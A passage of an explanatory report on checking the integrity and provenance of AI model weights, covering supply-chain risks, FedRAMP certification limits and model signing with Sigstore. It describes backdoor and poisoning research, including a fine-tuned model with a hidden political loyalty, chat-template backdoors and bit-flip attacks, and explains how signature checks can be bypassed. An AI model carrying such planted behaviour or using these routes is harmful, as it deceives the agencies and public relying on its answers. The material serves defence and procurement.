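# Verifying the integrity and provenance of model weights in deployed AI systems

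## What model weights are and where they can change

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. California's law on frontier AI, as published by Counsel Stack, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts. Together with the model's architecture, which fixes the order of the calculations, the weights determine how the model turns input into output. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the text so far through layers of arithmetic that use its weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The serving software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

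An engineer can work out what a script does by inspecting it, but cannot tell how a model will behave by reading the numbers in a checkpoint, which is one saved version of the model's weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) separates model files from ordinary software on this ground. Most customers never see the file. They send requests to an endpoint, a network address at which a provider answers with a named model, and they get text back. To know whether the right weights produced that text, they depend on evidence that other people gather at several points from training to deployment.

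### From training data to an answer

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer trains and publishes a model with eight billion weights. A second company adapts it to answer questions about public benefits. A hosting provider compresses the adapted model, loads it onto its own machines and sells a government agency access to it.

The developer starts by collecting text, much of it from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence the model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank poisoned training data as the main way to attack a model's behaviour, partly because an outsider can do it without breaking into anything. They cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker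 chose, such as a particular phrase in the request. The outsider can't be sure the documents will be used, since the developer's filters may remove them. The training data can also change by accident. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a changed routing rule or retry setting in the collection software can alter the mix of data while the sources and the training code stay the same.

Training then adjusts the weights after each batch of data, and the software saves checkpoints along the way. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) examines chip defects that can disturb the weights, and the corrections training applies to them, without raising an error. Staff with access to the training cluster, or an intruder with their credentials, could do more damage. According to Banerjee and Aarne, some crude tampering is easy to spot, because weights set to zero are visible and random noise makes the model's error jump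 compared with the logged record. They worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. Repeating the training would not expose the swap, because two untampered runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights.

The second company now fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Google (2025) notes in a blog post on model signing that different teams or companies usually handle these stages and pass the model along through shared repositories. Each handover is another chance to tamper with it. Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, but an insider can study the filters and write examples that get past them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, for example, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned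 an open model at three sizes to push users towards extreme harmful actions in favour of one politician, but only under narrow conditions. The rest of the time, the models acted as normal assistants.

The next step is quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory to run. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and a little over 4 gigabytes at about 4 bits each. A common method divides the weights into small blocks, keeps a shared scale for each block and replaces every weight with a small whole number. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.047 is stored as 2, which the software later converts back to 0.04. Quantization therefore changes nearly every weight slightly and produces a new file.

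Whoever does this conversion can change the model. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, observe that people who run models on their own machines typically use a quantized file, usually made by a third party, rather than the file the original developer signed. Even an honest conversion can give different bytes on different machines, because compiler settings affect the rounding. Among 198 of the most downloaded repositories for one popular format, Liu and Tsai found none that recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the file exactly. Some conversions also fail, and *Broken on Arrival* (2026) deals with quantized models in public registries that do not work at all.

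The file then sits in storage, where the registry's operator, the provider's administrators or an intruder with write access could replace it. The industry group Coalition for Secure AI's paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) singles out the period between the end of training and publication, when a malicious or compromised insider could alter the model before anyone vouches for it. The usual defence combines a hash with a signature. A hash is a short value computed from a file that in practice changes whenever any bit of the file changes. A signature shows cryptographically that the holder of a particular key approved a particular hash.

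To answer requests, the provider copies the weights from disk into the memory of its GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. A hash check on the disk copy does not detect later changes in GPU memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes an attack on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU using Rowhammer, a technique that reads some rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. One flipped bit cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56 to 80 percent. A single flip can do this much damage because, in the 16-bit format attacked, flipping the top bit of a small weight's exponent multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655.

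Their attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, and the memory's error correction was off, so the result does not directly apply to a provider that keeps customers apart and leaves error correction on. The result also does not show precise control, because the model loses most of its accuracy, which is easy to notice. *ROBBIN* (2026) addresses a subtler goal, planting a backdoor by flipping bits while the model is running. It reports that the attack also flips bits the attacker did not choose, which can spoil the backdoor or wreck the model.

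Finally, when a request from the agency arrives, the provider's software decides which server gets it. The provider, or a reseller between the provider and the customer, could send the request to a cheaper model without telling anyone. Requests can also go to the wrong server by mistake. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error in August 2025 that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The error affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour.

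### Seven questions that people run together

"Are the weights secure?" can mean any of the following, and each needs its own evidence.

- Are the weights safe from theft? A thief copies the file and may leave the original exactly as it was. *CloakLM* (2026) explains the motive: a competitor with stolen weights can run the model at negligible extra cost. Cloud security reviews such as the US government's FedRAMP look at access controls, which bear on this question. A California State Assembly analysis of the state's frontier AI bill names access to weights, modification of them and exfiltration (copying them out) as distinct events. For a model that anyone may download, theft is hardly an issue, while tampering still is.
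- Is the file unaltered? This is weight integrity: nobody has changed the weights without authorization since a stated point. The stated point matters, because a hash taken at publication cannot reveal a change made the day before.
- Where did the model come from, and what did its makers train it on? This is provenance, the documented origin of a model: who trained it, from which earlier model, on what data, and what anyone has done to it since.
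- Does the model hide planted behaviour? That is a question about what the weights do, and a genuine file with a full history can still fail it.
- Is that file the one in memory? The provider may have checked one file and loaded another. Some hardware can report hashes of what it has loaded, a technique called attestation.
- Is that model the one answering? This is served identity. Even if the right weights are in memory on one machine, the request may go to another.
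- Is it the one that the evaluators tested? A safety report may describe an earlier checkpoint, or the full-precision version of a model that customers only meet in quantized form.

Whether a provider serves the weights it claims to serve is a practical concern. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) recounts a mid-2024 audit by Gao and colleagues of nine commercial providers of Meta's open Llama models. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the output differed statistically from that of the weights Meta had released. The audit could not establish why, because quantization, a software difference or a deliberate swap would each produce such a result.

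The benefits model could pass signature and hash checks and still contain a backdoor. Suppose a contractor at the fine-tuning company secretly adds examples that teach the model to give a wrong appeal deadline whenever a question mentions a certain county, and nobody notices. The company computes a hash of the finished checkpoint, signs it and delivers the file. The hosting provider verifies the signature, recomputes the hash and finds that it matches. These checks correctly show that the file came from the company and hasn't changed since it was signed, but they don't detect the backdoor because it was already there when the company signed.

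Stronger provenance records would not necessarily help. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored checkpoint. Its chain of signed records is valid because the real cluster issued them. Liu and Tsai make the same point about conversion, where a dishonest quantizer can validly sign a backdoored file. Google and CoSAI, which both promote signing, accept this limit. Google makes its guarantee conditional on uncompromised training infrastructure, and CoSAI tells model producers to test their models as well as sign them.

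### Identical weights, different behaviour

A customer could get good answers to all seven questions and still see the model's behaviour change, because behaviour also depends on things other than the weights, such as the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's message. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026. To make its coding assistant less wordy, the company added a line to the system prompt asking for no more than 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, no more than 100 in a final response. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3 percent drop on one test for two models, and the company withdrew the line. A lower default for how long the assistant reasons and a bug that discarded its earlier reasoning had also made it worse,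 and none of these three changes involved the weights.

Sampling settings also affect the output, because they govern how the software picks a token from the model's probabilities. The software may always take the most probable token or draw at random from the most likely ones. Anthropic traced one fault in the 2025 incidents to a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration, even though the model had computed sensible probabilities.

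Serving software can also change a model's results without having a bug. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on five serving programs and a reference program, keeping the weights, prompts, numerical precision and hardware the same and always selecting the most probable token. On a test of school mathematics, one small reasoning model scored 78.5 percent on the reference program and 61.9 percent on the worst of the others. Its vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safety training changed by 8.9 percentage points. That model was an extreme case, and three of the five models had mathematics scores that stayed within 0.4 points across all the programs. Part of the variation came from default settings that an operator can correct. The rest came from small rounding differences, whose effects grow as the text gets longer because one changed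 token affects every token after it.

Rounding differences arise even within a single program. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that changing how many requests the software handles together altered the most probable next token on 1.0 percent of prompts, mostly where two tokens were nearly tied. The effect is much larger over a whole answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), replacing the code that computes attention (how much each token draws on the others) changed the text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. The new text is not necessarily worse, but customers cannot check whether two machines run the same weights by sending both the same prompt and expecting identical text. Some developers now account for these differences during fine-tuning. The method in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) fine-tunes a model through the exact quantized weights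 that users will receive and copies the arithmetic of the serving software.

For this reason Zhou and colleagues define what a customer should receive by output and not by file. Let M* be the model in the contract and S the system that actually answers. For every request x, they require

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

where D measures how far apart the two systems' probabilities for complete answers are, under the published sampling settings, and ε is a small allowance for harmless numerical differences. A provider with the correct weights and a faulty sampler can fail this test. A provider that has quietly quantized the model can pass it, if the effect on the answers stays below ε. The two parties have to agree on the size of ε, and a customer who sees only individual answers cannot tell whether the provider has kept to it.

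## What a FedRAMP Certification says about an AI service

A federal agency that buys access to the benefits model can't inspect the hosting provider's servers, so it usually starts from someone else's assessment. For cloud services in the United States, that normally means FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. ProPublica's investigation of the programme explains that before FedRAMP, every agency vetted cloud services separately, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. Now a provider goes through one assessment, and other agencies can rely on the result.

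FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced a rewrite of the programme's rules in June. The new Consolidated Rules for 2026 become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, and they rename a FedRAMP authorization a FedRAMP Certification. A law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, explains that the old name was easy to confuse with an "Authorization to Operate", a separate approval from an individual agency.

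### How to read a certification

FedRAMP's public Marketplace gives each certified service a profile, which consists of a class, a type and a path.

FedRAMP (2026) defines Classes A to D as degrees of assurance, from minimal at A to significant at D. Classes B, C and D replace the older levels Low, Moderate and High, which reflect how much damage a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. Class A is a new entry level for providers that plan to move up. An agency uses the class to decide what data it may put into the service. Google, for example, offers its Class B service for publicly releasable information of minimal sensitivity. The class does not measure the quality of the model, and the same model can be available at two different classes.

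The type is either Rev5 or 20x. Rev5 is the older approach and rests mainly on documented plans for meeting a list of controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. The newer 20x approach rests mainly on measured outcomes, which FedRAMP calls Key Security Indicators (KSIs). FedRAMP will take no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, so most new AI services will probably be certified through 20x. Services labelled "20x Pilot" earned their certification before the final rules came out. The Marketplace has displayed that label only since 21 October 2026, according to the changelog of FedRAMP (2026).

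The path shows where the certification came from. On the agency path, which remains only for Rev5, a federal agency sponsors and authorizes the service, and FedRAMP then reviews the result. On the program path, FedRAMP completes the official assessment itself.

Independent assessors do much of the checking on both paths. FedRAMP recognizes these firms, but the provider hires and pays them. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires them to verify that the provider's actual measures match the documented ones. They must do this at a technical level, reading code where appropriate, and may not rely only on documents or screenshots. FedRAMP also asks for a record of what the assessor examined, what evidence supported each result, and what failed or remained in dispute. Sometimes no outside firm is listed. Google's *FedRAMP overview*, for example, names FedRAMP as the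 independent assessor for the company's 20x certification.

The agency then decides for itself whether to use the service. It first has to work out whether FedRAMP applies to its planned use. In FedRAMP's examples, an AI coding assistant falls within the programme when it works on a private code repository, but not when it works on public code.

Certification also limits what an agency may demand. In a May 2026 public preview of its rules, FedRAMP (2026) barred agencies from adding their own security requirements unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. Agencies may ask general questions about the certification data, but must notify FedRAMP when they request additional information. Under this wording, an agency that wanted proof of which weights a provider had loaded would probably have to justify the demand.

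### Where the main AI services stand

*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 3 November 2026) reports that Perplexity was the first company to earn a Class C certification under the full 20x rules. Its platform had held Class B since February, according to an earlier FedRAMP Marketplace entry, *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*. OpenAI has a pilot certification, dated 9 January 2026 in the Marketplace, and announced the Moderate level, now Class C, in April. Google's Gemini for Government has a pilot 20x certification and an older Rev5 one, which it shares with the rest of Google Cloud.

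According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government*, the service runs under a High authorization that Palantir holds, with Schellman Compliance as the assessor. Anthropic has also started a 20x certification in its own name. Nearly 100 products, including Anthropic's, are at that stage.

| Service | Status in November 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform (OpenAI) | 20x Pilot, Class C | FedRAMP |
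| Gemini for Government (Google) | Rev5, Class D, within Google Cloud; also 20x, Class B | Google |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | 20x, Class C | Will |
| Claude for Government (Anthropic) | High, through Palantir's authorization | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's own 20x offering | Not yet certified | FedRAMP |

A company's name alone doesn't show whether a certification covers a particular request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* requires customers to send every API request to a separate government endpoint. Anthropic warns that Claude Enterprise, its ordinary business product, lacks FedRAMP authorization even when bought through Amazon's marketplace. Anthropic's models do run in FedRAMP High environments on Amazon's GovCloud and Google's Assured Workloads. An employee who uses the wrong endpoint may be using an identical model without any of the protections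 the assessor checked.

The certified services are not tied to particular checkpoints either. Google describes the coverage of its 20x certification only as "Generally available Gemini models". OpenAI adds new model snapshots to its government API as it releases them, and Anthropic updates Claude for Government with its latest commercial models. An agency may therefore be using a model that did not exist at the time of the assessment, though FedRAMP has rules on notifying customers of significant changes.

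FedRAMP has moved some AI services up the queue. Since August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) has given priority to conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers, provided that they meet five criteria:

- They have features that large organizations expect, including single sign-on, automated account set-up, role-based access control and real-time analytics.
- They keep each customer's data separate, and nothing a model learns from that data leaves the customer's environment without permission.
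- At least five of the large agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act want them, or the federal Chief Information Officers Council recommends them.
- Agencies can buy them through the GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a government-wide purchasing arrangement.
- They can meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first to qualify. By November 2025, Perplexity's platform was one of only two AI services with the designation (GSA, 2025). Only the data separation criterion concerns what a model has learned, and it is meant to stop an agency's information from leaking out through the model. An agency can't infer from the designation that anyone has checked where the weights came from or whether they have changed.

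### How the rules apply to weights

FedRAMP's rules never name model weights. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) sets out 46 indicators under ten headings, from identity management to recovery planning. None of them refers to AI models, weights, training data or model evaluations, and the only training they mention is for staff. FedRAMP's definitions mention generative AI once, to stop providers from using its output as a factual record of a system's state.

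The general wording does cover weights, though. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires the provider to include every information resource that is likely to handle federal customer data, or likely to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Federal customer data means anything an agency and its users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service. The weights come from the provider, so they are not federal customer data themselves. But the service answers an employee's question by running it through the weights, and FedRAMP's definition of "handle" includes any action with information, including processing. A provider would therefore struggle to argue that the model is out of scope.

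FedRAMP calls the technical part of that scope "machine-based information resources", a category that covers software, processes, services and "any other such capability, component, or resource" that relies mainly on computers. A model file easily fits this definition. Anthropic tells government customers that FedRAMP certifies cloud services and that AI models are software components, which is consistent with this reading. The model is a component of a certified service but has no certification of its own.

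Software that a provider delivers for an agency to install and run on its own systems is not a cloud service, so it falls outside FedRAMP's scope. If the agency downloaded the benefits model and ran it itself, FedRAMP's rules would not apply to the model file, though they could still apply to a rented cloud that the model ran on.

Some services depend on models that another company may be running. FedScoop reports, for example, that Perplexity's platform uses language models from other companies. If a third-party resource is not entirely within the assessed scope, the provider must document how it uses the resource, why it needs it, and how it reduces the potential impact on federal customer data. Since 2 November 2026, Marketplace pages have had a tab that lists certified and uncertified third-party resources separately. That tab is a sensible first place to look for a model that runs outside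 the assessed boundary.

The indicator that bears most directly on weight integrity is KSI-SVC-VRI. Its full text is "Use cryptographic methods to validate the integrity of machine-based information resources." FedRAMP relates it to several NIST controls, including these:

- SI-7 concerns detecting unauthorized changes to software, firmware and information.
- CM-14 prevents the installation of chosen components unless they carry a valid digital signature.
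- SR-10 calls for inspecting systems or components for tampering.
- SR-11 deals with counterfeit components.

FedRAMP added CM-14 and SR-11 to the list only on 13 October 2026. SI-7 is the most useful of these controls for weights because it covers information as well as software, so a provider can't easily avoid it by arguing that a model file is only data.

Even so, an agency shouldn't assume that anyone has hashed the weights. The provider decides what belongs to the service, within FedRAMP's rules, and the indicator does not specify which files to check or how often. A provider could show the assessor signed software images but load the weights, which are often too large to package with the software, from a separate store without checking them. An assessor who took FedRAMP's definitions seriously ought to object, but one who mainly compared the provider's measures with its documentation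 might find that they matched.

If the provider does the job well, it hashes the quantized benefits model when it stores the file and records the hash in its deployment system. Each server recomputes the hash before it loads the file. If an intruder has replaced the file, a disk has corrupted it or an engineer has copied in the wrong version, the hashes differ and the server does not start.

Other indicators require providers to log and monitor modifications to the service, and to limit each user and device to the resources it needs. Where reasonable, providers also have to make changes by redeploying version-controlled resources instead of editing them in place. These measures make it harder for someone to swap the weight file without permission, and make the provider more likely to notice if someone does.

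These checks all compare the file with the state the provider intended. FedRAMP defines drift as a change that departs from "the intended and assessed state". The contractor's backdoor in the earlier example would pass because it was in the file before the host recorded a hash. If the host later stores the weights at a still lower precision to save money, the new file becomes the intended one and also passes.

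The rules support provenance less strongly than integrity. Under SP 800-53's provenance control, SR-4, an organization keeps a record of the origin and history of chosen systems, components and data. FedRAMP's KSI mappings cite seven other controls from the same supply-chain family (SR-2, SR-3, SR-5, SR-6, SR-8, SR-10 and SR-11) but not SR-4.

Two indicators deal with supply chains. Under KSI-SCR-MIT, providers identify, review and mitigate potential supply chain risks. This is broad enough for an assessor to ask who fine-tuned a model. Under KSI-SCR-MON, providers monitor third-party software for upstream vulnerabilities. This works for the serving software, whose makers publish notices when they find a flaw, but not for a backdoor in the model that only its author knows about, because nobody will publish a notice about it.

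Whether SR-4 applies to a Rev5 service depends on the service's baseline, the set of controls required at its level. NIST's low, moderate and high baselines all omit SR-4, so organizations that use it have chosen to. FedRAMP builds on NIST's baselines but can add controls, and in March 2026 it proposed updates to its Rev5 baselines that included the supply-chain family. A reviewer should therefore check the baseline that applied to the service before concluding that its assessor had no duty to examine provenance.

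### When a changed model is a reportable incident

Suppose an intruder gets past the provider's checks and replaces the benefits model with one that gives wrong appeal deadlines, and the provider finds out a week later. FedRAMP uses the definition of an incident in federal law, which includes an occurrence that jeopardizes, without lawful authority, the integrity of information or an information system. The replacement surely qualifies. But the provider only has to report a "FedRAMP Reportable Incident", which is one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data.

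The replaced model may not meet that test. The questions employees typed are intact, and no outsider has read them. The answers are wrong, but the service produced them, and the definition of federal customer data covers what the agency supplies. On this reading, a provider could conclude that it has had an incident but doesn't have to report it to FedRAMP.

The conclusion is harder to defend if employees save the answers in case files that the service stores, or if the model can edit the agency's records by itself, because a wrong answer can then corrupt the agency's data. If a replacement model passed employees' questions to an outsider, the incident would plainly be reportable.

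The new rules narrowed the duty to report incidents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, providers previously had to report even a potential loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability within one hour, whatever the severity. The deadline for a first report now depends on the class of the service and the severity of the incident, ranging from 15 minutes for the more serious incidents in a Class D service to one business day for the mildest in Class A or B.

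FedRAMP's severity ratings come with definitions of customer effects, which mostly cover interrupted service and compromised customer data. The mildest category is for minor inconveniences such as reduced performance. A model that stays online but gives fluent, wrong answers doesn't fit well anywhere on that scale.

If the provider itself swaps in a cheaper model, that may not be an incident, because the provider has authority over its own system. The swap would count only if it broke a law or a policy. FedRAMP notes that a contract with a particular agency can require a provider to protect more than federal customer data. An agency that wants to be told about altered weights would do better to require this in the contract than to rely on the incident rule.

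### The authorization of GCC High

ProPublica reported that assessors did not get to see what was in scope for GCC High, a set of Microsoft's Office 365 services for sensitive government data. Its reporting drew on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The argument so far has assumed that assessors do get to see what is in scope. The case predates 20x and does not concern AI models, but it shows how FedRAMP acted when a provider's evidence fell short.

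The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020, after an outside assessor reviewed it, and the package reached FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypts data moving between servers. They suggested starting with one service, the email platform Exchange Online, but never got the detail they wanted even for that service. FedRAMP ended the engagement in October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions.

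A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team reviewed two of GCC High's many services and found problems it considered fundamental, including with how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, largely because agencies across Washington were already using it. In an attached cover report, according to people familiar with it, FedRAMP described the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks.

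A former reviewer told ProPublica that two assessors Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted to FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos says that it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. Coalfire declined to respond.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation throughout, and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. In *Built on Trust*, a reply on the company's blog, Microsoft vice-president Lorimer (2026) called the reporting flawed and described an exhaustive technical review by agencies, accredited assessors and FedRAMP. Lorimer says large cloud services normally have repeated exchanges with reviewers and receive an authorization with a plan for fixing the remaining items.

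The GSA, which speaks for FedRAMP, did not answer ProPublica's written questions about GCC High, but it defended the programme in general and pointed to significant reforms since 2020. It also said FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide.

Some of ProPublica's evidence comes from unnamed people, and outsiders can't judge how good Microsoft's documents were. The written finding is harder to dismiss. Microsoft says it never received that feedback, but this doesn't deny that the team wrote it. The GSA's statement about FedRAMP's role matters most to anyone reading a certification today, because it implies that a service can be certified while serious questions about it remain open. An agency that saw only the Marketplace entry for GCC High would have missed the warning in the cover report.

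Documents can also leave things out. Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that engineers in China had been helping to maintain cloud systems the department used, although it prohibits non-citizens from such work. Microsoft acknowledges that its written security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers. It says it told Justice officials about them before 2020, and it has since ended the practice. An assessor who checks a provider's measures against its documents may not find what the documents omit, which could include a model's origin or a later change to its weights.

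The 20x process may do better, since assessors now have to examine the measures themselves. But FedRAMP has few people to check the assessors' work. ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had roughly two dozen staff and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. In the GCC High case, its reviewers could not establish in years of review how an email service encrypts data, which their rules explicitly required. They seem unlikely to look closely at model weights, which the rules don't mention.

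### Who can see what the assessors checked

The answer for a particular service would be in its certification package, the file of evidence a provider must give FedRAMP (FedRAMP, 2026). Most of it is not public. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) notes that certification data usually remains the provider's intellectual property and is not federal information.

FedRAMP's Marketplace entry, *Gemini for Government*, directs readers to the vendor for the package. Google takes requests by email, and it publishes some material, including an inventory of services, security policies and configuration guidance. OpenAI (2026) invites agencies to examine its assessment scope and supporting evidence in an online portal, and to write to the company for access to the package. Anthropic gives instructions for requesting its package through its sales contacts. Outsiders therefore don't know whether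 an assessor at any of these companies has ever verified the hash of a model file.

An agency with access to the package can find out more. The part to read is the Security Decision Record, in which the provider documents how it meets each FedRAMP practice, along with the assessor's findings. Four details under KSI-SVC-VRI would settle most of what a certification can establish about weights:

- whether the provider lists its model files among the resources it checks
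- where the expected hash comes from, since a hash that the provider computed on arrival proves less than one that the model's developer signed
- when the check runs, which could be once at download or every time a server loads the file
- whether the assessor watched the check reject an altered file.

If the record mentions only software images, the certification gives the agency no evidence that the weights are intact, whatever its class.

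## Checking a model file with hashes and signatures

In the benefits example, the hosting provider receives a folder of files from the fine-tuning company. Before loading the model, the provider can check that the folder is the one the company approved. The agency can't run this check because it never holds the files, but it can ask the provider for the signature and a record of the result. For an open model, anyone who downloads the files can run the same check.

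### The procedure

1. Find out who should have signed the model, using a source other than the place that supplied the files. For the benefits model, this could be an email address or a certificate named in the contract.
2. Check the signature on the manifest, a list of the model's files and their hashes. The signature must belong to the expected signer. If the signer uses a public log, check that the log contains the signature.
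3. Hash every file received and compare the results with the manifest. A changed, missing or extra file counts as a failure.
4. Load the model only if every check has passed.

In symbols, the manifest M pairs each file path pᵢ with a hash hᵢ, and s is the signature on M. The provider accepts the folder if

Verify(k, M, s) is true, the folder contains exactly the paths p₁ … pₙ, and H(fᵢ) = hᵢ for every file fᵢ

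where k is the expected signer's public key and H is the hash function.

CoSAI tells model users to confirm who signed a model before they check anything else. An attacker can alter a model, write a new manifest and sign it with their own key, and the signature will still pass the mathematical check. The separate source in step 1 is easy to neglect. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, for example, has users download the certificate from the same online service as the model and its signature. An intruder who controlled that service could replace all three. A user who had saved the certificate earlier, or confirmed it with NVIDIA some other way, would notice the change.

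Step 4 has to cover missing signatures as well as bad ones, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature (Kliukovkin, 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*). A system that only prints a warning and loads the model anyway therefore gives no protection against that attacker. Refusing to load the model does let the attacker stop the service from starting, but Kliukovkin accepts this as the better outcome.

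An attacker can also supply an older version of the model that the right company signed, perhaps one with a known flaw. Its signatures and hashes are all valid. To prevent this, the provider has to specify the model and version it expects, or better still the exact hash.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore work

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature file that covers all of a model's files. The signature file is stored beside the model, so the publisher can add it without repackaging the weights. The publisher can sign with an ordinary private key, a company certificate or the open-source signing project Sigstore.

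With an ordinary key, the publisher has to keep the same secret safe for years. With Sigstore, the signer instead logs in through an identity provider, such as their employer's login system. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a public key to that identity for a short time, and the software signs the manifest with the matching private key. Anyone checking the signature has to specify both the identity and the identity provider, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. An email address isn't enough, because a different provider might vouch for the same address.

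Sigstore also records each signing in a transparency log, a public list that lets people add entries but not remove them. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the whole log. To prove that an entry is included, the log supplies the hashes needed to recalculate that final hash, about log₂ n of them for n entries, or around 30 for a billion entries.

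The log makes misuse of an identity visible but doesn't prevent it. According to Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, publishers should watch the log for signatures in their name that they didn't make. If nobody at the fine-tuning company does this, a fraudulent entry could go unnoticed.

### What the manifest has to cover

A model also includes files that are far smaller than its weights, but some of them can change its answers just as much.

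| File | Purpose | What an attacker could do if it is unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| Weight shards | Hold the weights, which large models split across several files | Replace one shard and leave the others alone |
| Tokenizer | Converts text to token numbers and back | Swap two entries, so that the model's "denied" reaches the employee as "approved" |
| Configuration | Gives the number of layers and other settings | Change a setting so that the model runs badly |
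| Chat template | Arranges the system prompt and the user's message into the text the model processes | Add a hidden instruction to every request |

The chat template is probably the easiest part of a release to overlook, because it looks like formatting. Liu and Tsai cite researchers who planted backdoors in templates without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and metadata that people add or edit after signing. Signing the entire release and checking it when the model runs would stop that attack. But publishers on open model hubs rarely do this, because they treat templates as code that users are free to edit.

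The standard software does better by default. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, it uses SHA-256, a widely used hash function, to hash every file in the model's folder except those belonging to the version-control program Git. Users can exclude other files, but the signer and the checker have to use the same list of exceptions. Excluding a README file is harmless, but if the chat template is excluded, the signature stays valid whatever the template contains. A reviewer should therefore ask to see the list of exceptions as well as the result.

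### Who signs models and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to CoSAI. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore under a named company address, but IBM's *Signature verification* still describes the feature as experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, automatically signs each uploaded model with the uploader's account identity, then checks the signature and displays the result.

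Checking signatures is less advanced than signing. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that enforcing signatures when a service downloads a model "remains manual". NVIDIA's packaged model servers, for example, automatically compare downloaded files with expected checksums, which work like hashes, but a customer who wants to verify the signature has to find the right model version, download three items and run a separate command. There seems to be no public count of how many providers verify signatures.

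Kliukovkin's main example is KServe, widely used software for running models on clusters of servers. A cluster's security rules can check the signature on a program before allowing it to start. In the usual KServe set-up, however, the weights are downloaded from online storage after that check, and nothing verifies them. Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, has proposed checking hashes and signatures during the download, and the project was still reviewing the proposal in July. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that checks signatures on such clusters, but operators have to install it and mark which jobs it should check.

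Hashing a model file as it downloads adds too little time to justify skipping it. For a 140-gigabyte artifact, about the size of a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, Kliukovkin measured a download time of 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1 percent to that time. Hashing it afterwards added 53 percent, because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again. These tests didn't include the time needed to verify signatures, which doesn't depend on the size of the model. A check at download can't detect changes made afterwards, so checks at load time matter too.

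### When a signed model is converted to 8 bits

Suppose an evaluator tests the benefits model at 16 bits, and the fine-tuning company signs that checkpoint. The hosting provider then converts the weights to 8 bits to save memory. The conversion is legitimate, but it changes the file's hash, so a check against the company's manifest fails just as it would if an attacker had replaced the file.

CoSAI's answer is for whoever alters a model to sign the new version, and for the signatures to form a chain. If A is the hash of the 16-bit file and B is the hash of the 8-bit file, the agency would need the following records:

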